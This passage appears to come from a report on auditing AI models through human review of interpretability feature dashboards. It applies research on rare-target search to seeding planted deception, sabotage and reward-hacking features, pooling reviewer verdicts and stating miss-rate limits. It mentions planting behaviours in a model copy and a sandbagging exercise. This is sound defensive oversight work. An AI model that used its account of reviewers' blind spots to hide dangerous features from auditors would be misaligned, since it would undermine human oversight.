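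Making the boxes optional worked less well. In Kunar's other experiment, students could ask for the boxes after giving a first verdict, but did so on only 34% of the images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, though they made fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%).

An audit team could hide the label until the reviewer has read the examples and given a first verdict. Kunar's results suggest this would help most when a label or highlighted snippet draws attention to the wrong thing. It might not help the reviewer catch a dangerous feature that the software has rated harmless, which is the case an auditor should worry about most. But a dashboard label, unlike a missing box, gives the reviewer a harmless explanation, so hiding it could help more than those results suggest.

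The measures can now be sorted by what they most likely change:

| Measure | Effect on hits | Effect on false alarms | Most likely change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat image projection | Probably more | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bursts with feedback | More | More in the 2007 experiment | Lower criterion, sometimes higher d′ |
| Catch trials | More | Many more when targets are hard to tell apart | Lower criterion |
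| Probe trials | More, for targets like the probes | No clear change | Better search for those targets, perhaps a lower criterion |
| Split search | No clear benefit for rare targets | No clear benefit | Neither |
| Similarity search | No detectable loss when targets are rare | One on every display without a target | No criterion for "absent" |
| Software marks after a first verdict | More than with immediate marks | No clear change | Lower criterion |

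None of these measures reliably improves discriminability for every kind of target. To do that, an audit team would probably have to give reviewers better evidence, such as whole documents instead of snippets, or the results of turning the feature up and down.

### What could serve as a seed in a feature audit?

Nobody appears to have published a test of seeded targets on feature dashboards, so auditors have to design the targets by extrapolating from airport screening and laboratory studies.

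The easiest seed to make is a known dangerous feature with a new label. If a team has established that a feature is active when a model games its own grading, it could replace the label "reward hacking" with one that labeling software might have written, such as "test files and scores". The reviewer then has to find the danger in the examples. With the original label, the seed would mostly measure whether reviewers can recognize a warning.

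The team could make a more realistic seed by planting a behavior in a copy of the audited model. For example, it could train the copy to promote a dessert brand, run it through the usual software, and look for a feature that is active during the promotion. If turning the feature down reduces the promotion, the team has good evidence that the feature is a valid target. The software then produces the whole page, so nobody has to forge any of it. But training the copy takes much more work than changing a label, and the SAE may not contain such a feature. Planted behaviors may also leave clearer traces than natural ones, as Sheshadri and colleagues warned about their own models.

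Reviewers must not be able to recognize seeds as planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 fictional threats from a European airport, and the screeners judged 34% to have a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario. For example, some guns appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others lay on top of a small purse, an unrealistic hiding place. The problem affected 65% of the threats the software had placed among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those in bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners could learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons.

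Reviewers could recognize a seeded dashboard by a label in a different style, snippets from an unfamiliar collection of texts, or promoted words that don't match the examples. The best protection is to put harmless features through the same process. The queue should include some of the dessert model's ordinary features for every seed taken from that model, and some relabeled harmless features for every relabeled dangerous one. False alarms on these harmless features would also show whether reviewers were reacting to danger or just to oddness.

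How many seeds a team needs depends on what they are for. The earlier example of a filtered queue had 10,019 dashboards, 19 of them dangerous. The number of seeds, s, that would bring the total prevalence to p satisfies

(19 + s) ÷ (10,019 + s) = p

Raising target prevalence to 3% takes about 290 seeds, or five hours of reading at a minute each. Reaching 10% takes about 1,090 seeds, or 18 hours, and reaching 50% takes nearly 10,000, which doubles the work. If the miss rate followed the logarithmic slope from the 2005 tool search, raising prevalence from 0.19% to 10% would lower the miss rate from about 40% to 16%, so reviewers would find four or five more of the 19 dangerous features. This estimate is optimistic because some dangerous features may not resemble the seeds and the slope may not continue below 1%.

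Too many seeds can raise false alarms. Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* quotes research in which a target prevalence of 98% made people so ready to report a target that false alarms rose. A seed share of about 10% seems a reasonable starting point, and the team can adjust it if false alarms on the harmless pages increase.

Reviewers also have to accept the scheme. *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* asked radiologists about adding fictional patients to their work. Of the 153 who replied, about a tenth of those invited, 31% thought it a good idea and 44% did not. Most worried about losing time for clinical work (89%) and about confusion when they tried to report a fictional finding (84%), and 63% expected to be distracted by constantly wondering what was real. Software can prevent much of the confusion by identifying a seed as soon as the reviewer gives a verdict,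 before anyone follows up. Telling reviewers about the seeds they missed is at least as important, since they would otherwise get feedback only on what they flagged.

### Dangers that nobody can seed

A team can make seeds only for dangers that somebody has already found or imagined. A team that has made a seed about epicycles still has none for the next strange objective. Practice on one danger may not help reviewers find others. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, the probes did not help participants find a letter that never appeared in them.

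Other results show some transfer between similar targets. In the 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, showing people one kind of tool often helped them find a rare kind, but showing them a water bottle on 44% of trials did not help them find a gun. Arthur Kramer's group trained 16 people to spot knives in luggage. Their improvement did not carry over to knives of different sizes, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. Becker and colleagues think a varied set of probes might prepare people for a whole category, such as weapons, but nobody has shown this yet.

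Seeds could make a reviewer worse at finding unfamiliar dangers by drawing attention to pages that resemble the seeds. In that experiment, participants were slightly worse than before at finding the letter without probes, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

A team should therefore use many kinds of seed and keep one kind in reserve. For example, reviewers might get feedback on seeds for deception, sabotage and weapons, but not on a few seeds in the queue with planted commercial or political aims. If detection of the first group rose over several weeks and detection of the reserved seeds did not, the team would know that reviewers were only getting better at finding the kinds they got feedback on. Good results on the reserved seeds would be encouraging, but they could not show how reviewers would do with an unforeseen danger, because someone had to think of those seeds too.

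Another approach is to train people on what is harmless. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices learned to recognize 14 categories of permitted items and could then search simulated bags effectively by ruling those items out. New auditors could study the common families of harmless features, such as grammar, formatting and place names, and flag any feature that fits none of them. This training would help much less with a feature for epicycles, because it fits into a harmless family, the history of science.

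### A question that forces a ranking

Dashboards could use a version of similarity search. The reviewer would see ten pages together and always have to choose the one that would be hardest to explain if nothing were wrong with the model, rather than judge whether each page is dangerous. Nobody has tested this on dashboards.

In theory, a forced choice protects against a strict criterion because "none of them" is not an answer. Suppose that one of the ten pages is dangerous. The reviewer picks it if it seems more suspicious than all nine harmless pages, which happens with probability

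P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)⁹ dx

Here φ is the standard bell curve, and x is how suspicious the dangerous page looks, measured from the middle of the harmless curve. Φ(x)⁹ is the chance that all nine harmless pages look less suspicious than the dangerous one. The formula does not include the criterion. When d′ is 2, P is about 67%. If the reviewer picks the two most suspicious pages instead of one, the chance of including the dangerous page is about 83%.

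A yes-or-no reviewer with the same d′ and a c of 1 finds 50% of the targets, and an ideal reviewer who only minimizes errors finds 10% at a prevalence of 1%. Ranking finds 67% when the reviewer picks one page in ten, but a reviewer who could hold a steady criterion and flag 10% of the harmless pages would find 76%. Ranking does worse in that comparison because it wastes picks on batches with nothing suspicious and runs out of picks in batches with several suspicious pages. It makes sense only if reviewers can't keep their criterion steady, which is what most of the evidence on rare targets suggests.

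In the queue of 10,019 dashboards, picking one page in ten would send about 1,000 on for further work, including about 13 of the 19 dangerous ones. Prevalence among the picks would be about 1.3%, seven times higher than before but still low. Asking the same reviewer to confirm each pick with a yes or no would risk bringing back the low-prevalence effect, as it did for Gillies and Kosovicheva. It would be better to run an automated experiment on each pick, such as testing whether turning the feature up changes what the model does in situations where it should be irrelevant.

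Ranking would not raise d′, and a reviewer could still choose the most alarming label without reading the examples. The wording of the question is meant to help with dangers that contain no alarming words, but a page about epicycles may not seem hard to explain either. A team could test the method by randomly assigning batches with the same seeds to ranking or yes-or-no review. It would need to compare the two at an equal number of follow-ups, because ranking could otherwise look better only because it flagged more.

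## How should an audit be staffed, and how should verdicts be combined?

A second reviewer can catch features that the first one misses, but this helps only if the team's rule for combining verdicts lets a single flag count. Majority voting, the most familiar rule, can miss more rare targets than one reviewer working alone. Gunnar Epping and colleagues demonstrate this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* and test several ways to avoid it.

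### Why a majority vote can make misses worse

Epping and colleagues used data from 57 students who sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. The students knew what share of the pictures showed blasts but did not learn whether their answers were right. In the group that saw 10% blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them. The researchers simulated panels by drawing one, three, five or seven students' answers to each picture at random and taking the majority verdict. Larger panels missed more blasts. In a similar experiment with 25% blasts, where the average student found more than half of them, larger panels missed fewer.

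If three reviewers each miss a share m of the targets, and their errors are independent, a majority misses a target whenever at least two of them do:

majority misses = 3m²(1 − m) + m³

With m = 0.511, this is 51.6%, slightly worse than one reviewer. If one flag is enough, the panel misses a target only when all three reviewers do, which happens m³ of the time, or 13.3%. The price is more false alarms. Suppose each reviewer flags 5% of harmless pages, a figure invented for this example:

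| Rule | Targets missed | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 51.1% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 51.6% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three | 13.3% | 14.3% |

A single reviewer could also find more targets by flagging more readily. But with these rates and the equal bell curves used earlier, one reviewer who accepted a 14.3% false-alarm rate would find about 71% of the targets, whereas the three reviewers find 87%. The extra reviewers therefore add information as well as flags. Under a majority vote, that information only reduces false alarms.

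*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) gives a general rule for large panels. The share of flags that triggers action should lie between the members' false-alarm rate and their hit rate. Here those rates are 5% and 48.9%, so requiring a majority sets the threshold slightly too high. Out of 100 independent reviewers, about 49 would flag a target and about 5 would flag a harmless page. A team that acted on 25 flags would hardly ever be wrong, while one that waited for 51 would miss most of the targets.

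Rarer targets should require fewer votes. Reviewers who expect few targets already demand more evidence before flagging a feature, and requiring a majority adds to that caution.

### Ratings instead of votes

Epping and colleagues tested remedies on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images to compete for small cash prizes. Blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels. One image in three had a known answer, which people learned after responding. The researchers divided the 290 participants into four groups. Blasts made up 20% of the known-answer images for two groups and 50% for the other two. In each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other gave a probability.

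When 20% of the known images were blasts, people missed 35–40% of the blasts among the unlabeled images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. How they answered made little difference. When half of the known images were blasts, people missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer. That looks like a lower criterion, the same change most seeding schemes produce.

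Probabilities were more useful when the researchers pooled nine people's answers to each image. With 20% blasts in the feedback, a majority of nine yes-or-no votes missed 28% of the blasts, while the average of nine probabilities missed far fewer. Juni and Eckstein, in *The wisdom of crowds for visual search*, also found that averaging people's confidence beats a majority vote. Their eye-movement data suggest this is because people rarely search a whole image, so only some of them look straight at any given target. Those people can be very sure of it, and an average gives their certainty more weight than a vote does. Averaging would likewise give more weight to a confident reviewer who was the only one to read the crucial example on a long dashboard.

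The lowest miss rate came from correcting the probabilities with a formula that stretches and shifts them:

ln[q/(1 − q)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

Here p is the original probability and q is the corrected one. The researchers chose α and β to fit the images with known answers. Correcting each person's answers separately raised the individual miss rate to about 60%, and the average of nine corrected answers still missed more than half of the blasts. When the researchers then corrected the average as well, the miss rate fell to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%.

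The second correction helps because averaging ratings doesn't accumulate the evidence behind them. Suppose that 20% of cells are blasts and nine people each give a particular cell a 30% chance of being one. Each person's impression raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.43, a factor of 1.71. If the nine impressions were independent, together they would multiply the odds by about 128 and bring the probability to 97%. But the average is still 30%, so the cell counts as harmless. In one example from the study, about three-quarters of the images with pooled ratings between 29% and 43% were in fact blasts. With α and β both set to 3, for instance, the correction would turn a pooled rating of 35% into 76% and one of 10% into 3%.

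An audit team would struggle to copy the whole procedure, because nine readers per page is expensive and most audits will have a prevalence far below 20%. The correction also depends on how well the known answers represent the real targets. If seeds are easier to spot than real dangerous features, the corrected ratings for the real features will be too low.

Two parts of the method are easy to adopt, though. Reviewers can give a probability with each verdict, and the team can keep the seeds that provide feedback separate from those that measure performance, as Epping and colleagues advise. Good labels also matter if the team later trains a pre-filter on them. Image classifiers trained on the nine-vote labels missed 24% of the blasts, nearly as many as the labels themselves.

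### Targets that everyone misses

Pooling verdicts helps most when reviewers miss different targets. Chen and Howe cite an experiment by Wolfe's group in which two people searched the same images, and when one missed the target, the other tended to miss it too. A shared bias can have this effect. When rarity makes every reviewer require more evidence before flagging a feature, they all miss the dangerous features whose pages contain the weakest evidence, so a second reviewer doesn't catch what the first one missed.

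*Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024) shows how to measure repeated misses. People searched each display for a T among Ls on two occasions. If misses are random, the share of targets that a person misses both times should equal the product of the two miss rates. The share was close to that product when the letters were clear. When the letters varied in contrast and appeared on a cloudy background, people missed the same target both times more often than random misses would predict, especially if the target was faint.

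A team can extend this calculation to two reviewers and a set of seeds. If the reviewers miss shares P₁ and P₂ of the seeds, and both miss a share P₁₂, then the share that neither of them could find is roughly

d = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) ÷ (1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂)

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of the seeds, and 15% of the seeds are missed by both. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 9%. Then d, the share of targets that look harmless to everyone, is about 11%, and adding more reviewers like them could not push misses below that level. If d were 30% for the earlier panel of three, the "any one flags" rule would miss 32% of targets instead of 13%.

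The team should therefore pair reviewers who miss few of the same practice seeds. Suppose reviewer A misses 20% of the seeds, B misses 25% and C misses 35%. If 15% of the seeds get past both A and B, but only 7% get past both A and C, then C is the better partner for A despite being the weakest of the three. The team would need about 200 practice seeds to be reasonably sure of a difference that size.

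### Double reading in breast screening

The best data on pairs of reviewers come from breast screening. In Norway, two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). If every score is 1, the woman is cleared automatically. If either radiologist gives a score of 2 or more, the pair discuss the case and decide whether to recall her for tests, consulting a third radiologist if they can't agree.

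*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women screened under this system. Screening found 3,024 cancers, and for 697 of them (23%) one of the two radiologists had scored the images as normal. About 10% of all the women's cases went to discussion, and 60% of those were dismissed. Another 911 cancers were found within two years, before the next screening. Of these women's cases, 117 had been dismissed after discussion, and both radiologists had cleared another 735.

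These figures allow a rough check on whether the readers' errors were independent. If they were, and the readers were equally good, the number of visible cancers that both missed would be about

(flagged by one)² ÷ (4 × flagged by both) = 697² ÷ (4 × 2,327) ≈ 52

Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which 20–25% of cancers that appeared between screenings were visible on the earlier images. That would be 147 to 184 of the 735, about three times as many as we would expect if the experts' misses were independent. This count excludes any overlooked cancers found at the next screening. Tumors are easier to see in hindsight, so the true ratio may be lower, but the experts seem to have overlooked many of the same cancers.

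Double reading still improves detection. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which covers 257,671 Danish mammograms, the first reader alone detected 63.7% of cancers. Two readers, with arbitration when they disagreed, detected 73.9%, and the false-alarm rate was about 2% in both cases. Two independent readers who each detected 63.7% would together detect 87% if either could recall a woman alone. The actual rate was presumably lower because the readers shared some misses, nobody could have seen some of the cancers, and arbitrators overruled some correct flags.

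Arbitrators also have to look for rare targets. In *Arbitration cancers*, Garnett (2011) counted 5,635 cases that went to a third reader in one English service. Of these, 1,519 were recalled and 128 were cancers, or one in 44. In *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, Robinson and Johnston (2024) found 40 cancers among 815 disagreements at another UK unit, or one in 20. Whoever settles disagreements in an audit will be in a similar position, and may grow reluctant to believe flags.

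### Software as one of the readers

A large randomized trial in Sweden tested a way to screen mammograms with fewer human readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 105,934 women. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, software rated each scan's risk and gave the radiologists detection support. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk scans, and two read the high-risk scans, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

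Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with the software, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Such gains take a lot of data to confirm. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the increase in detection was not yet statistically significant in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

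The trial is good evidence that well-placed human readings can work better than reading everything twice. It can't separate the effect of the risk ratings from that of the detection support, because the same women had both. An audit can't count on the same benefit, because developers can train and test screening software on confirmed cancers, but nobody has a comparable collection of confirmed dangerous features. A page about epicycles would probably get a low risk rating and therefore only one reader.

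Another arrangement keeps both human readers and adds software as a third. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which the radiologists didn't see the software's results. Any scan the software scored above a set risk threshold went to the consensus discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement suits an audit better, because the software can add flags without replacing a human reader. A rule like this might have made the blue team in the sandbagging game follow up on Cedar's high probe scores.

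### A worked audit plan

The plan below applies these findings to dashboards. Its quantities are invented, and a real team should replace them with its own measurements. Suppose that the queue contains 5,000 ordinary dashboards and 250 seeds, and that two people independently spend three minutes on each page:

5,250 pages × 3 minutes × 2 readers = 31,500 minutes = 525 hours

At four hours of reading a day, in sittings of no more than an hour, this takes about 131 reader-days, or 22 working days for six readers. The queue has the following contents:

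| Pages | Number | Do readers learn the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the audited model that passed the pre-filter | 4,750 | No |
| Practice seeds for deception, sabotage and weapons | 120 | Yes |
| Harmless pages to match the practice seeds | 120 | Yes |
| Measurement seeds for deception | 60 | No |
| Measurement seeds for planted commercial aims | 60 | No |
| One-off seeds on odd subjects, such as epicycles | 10 | No |
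| Harmless pages to match the last three groups | 130 | No |

Half of the pages with feedback are targets, as in the balanced condition on DiagnosUs, but each reader would see only about four such pages a day, so the benefit would probably be smaller. Raising the share of seeds from 4.8% to the 10% suggested earlier would take about 306 more seeds and 31 more reading hours. The extra reading is little work, but making that many good seeds may take a lot.

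#### Choosing and blinding the readers

In each pair, one reader should know interpretability well enough to judge whether the examples support a label. The other might come from a field that deals with people who hide what they are doing, such as fraud investigation or computer security. Readers with different backgrounds should be less likely to miss the same features, though nobody has tested this on dashboards.

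People vary widely in how well they find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) cites an experiment with 40 people in which 3 found none of the rare targets and 8 found all of them. In the paper's own study, 141 students did a letter search and several short tests. Their scores when half of the displays had a target correlated at 0.67 with their scores when only 10% did, explaining about 45% of the variation in the low-prevalence scores. Adding measures of visual memory, vigilance, control of attention and introversion raised this to just over half. If reading dashboards is similar, a team can choose readers with a short test in which seeds are common, instead of one with thousands of pages and rare seeds.

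Each reader works through the queue in a different random order and can't see the other's answers. Readers know that the queue contains seeds but not which pages are seeds, and the people who made the seeds don't serve as readers. The software hides the machine-written label until the reader has looked at the examples and given a first probability. After seeing the label, the reader gives a final probability and a verdict.

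#### The escalation rule

A page goes to a third person if either reader flags it. Suppose each reader misses 30% of the targets and flags 5% of the harmless pages. The table's false-alarm counts are calculated as if all 4,750 features from the audited model were harmless, since nearly all of them will be, and as if the two readers' false alarms were independent. The third column uses the earlier example, in which both readers miss the same 15% of the targets.

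| Rule | Targets missed if errors are independent | Targets missed if errors overlap | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader only | 30% | 30% | 238 |
| Both readers must flag | 51% | 45% | 12 |
| Either reader may flag | 9% | 15% | 463 |

Requiring both readers to flag a page would find fewer targets than using one reader alone. If the third person spends 20 minutes on each page, the 463 false alarms from the "either" rule take 154 hours. Software should also send the third person the 1% of pages it scores as most suspicious, whatever the readers thought. That adds at most 48 pages and 16 hours, bringing the total to just under 700 hours.

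A second reader seems worth the time if an extra dangerous feature could reveal a hidden objective. If 0.19% of the 4,750 features are dangerous, as in the earlier filtered queue, there are about nine to find. The second reader would help the team find between one and two more of them, and would add 262 hours of reading and 75 hours of follow-up. That is roughly 180 to 250 hours for each extra dangerous feature. A team that can't spare the hours could copy the Swedish trial and give a second reading only to the fifth of pages that software rates as riskiest, which would reduce reading time to 315 hours. The team should then compare its results on the deception seeds with those on the odd ones, because the software is more likely to leave the odd ones with a single reader.

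#### Who decides

The third person should look at whole documents and test what happens when the feature is turned up or down, because rereading the same dashboard would repeat the original judgment with the same evidence and the same low prevalence. To clear a page, they have to write down which result explains the suspicion away. The reader who flagged the page sees that explanation, and the page stays open if they object. A team can still miss a target after someone has flagged it, as happened with the 117 Norwegian women whose cases were dismissed in discussion.

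The final report should list every escalated page and its outcome, so that a clear case can't drop out of the summary, as one did in the test with overt saboteurs. The audit lead, who should not work for the team that built the model, decides what the report concludes. A named executive decides whether to release the model and has to answer in writing for each page still open.

### What the audit may claim

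Suppose that the readers find all 60 measurement seeds for deception, meaning that at least one of the pair flags each of them. If the true miss rate for such seeds were m, the chance of this result would be (1 − m)⁶⁰. That chance drops to 5% when

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the pair's miss rate for this kind of seed is below about 5%. A handy approximation for a perfect score is 3 divided by the number of seeds. The limit rises quickly when readers miss a few:

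| Deception seeds found, out of 60 | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 59 | 7.7% |
| 57 | 12.4% |
| 55 | 16.7% |

Only excellent readers are likely to find all 60 seeds. At the plan's 9% miss rate, the chance of finding them all is less than half a percent, and readers would typically miss five or six. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the team would need to use 299 seeds of a single kind and find every one.

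Readers see the seeds and the real features in the same queue, so tiredness and expectations should affect both about equally. But the limit applies to real deception features only if they are as easy to recognize as the seeds, which nobody can check until some real ones turn up. It also doesn't carry over to a later audit without seeds, where the same readers would come across targets much less often.

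The seeds provide no evidence about the miss rate for kinds of feature that the team did not seed. Sixty deception seeds, for example, don't show how often reviewers miss planted commercial aims, so those have their own 60. Finding all ten one-off seeds would put the miss rate below 26%, but only for similar oddities.

The limit also leaves out features that never reached the readers. With the hypothetical losses from earlier, only 58% of dangerous features would reach readers in recognizable form, so readers who missed 5% of those would find 55% of the total.

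If the readers find every planted deception feature but no real ones, the team could fairly write: "We found no deception features among the 4,750 we read. Our readers found all 60 that we planted, so we are 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of features like those. We do not know how many deception features our software failed to show them, or how well they would recognize kinds of danger we did not plant."
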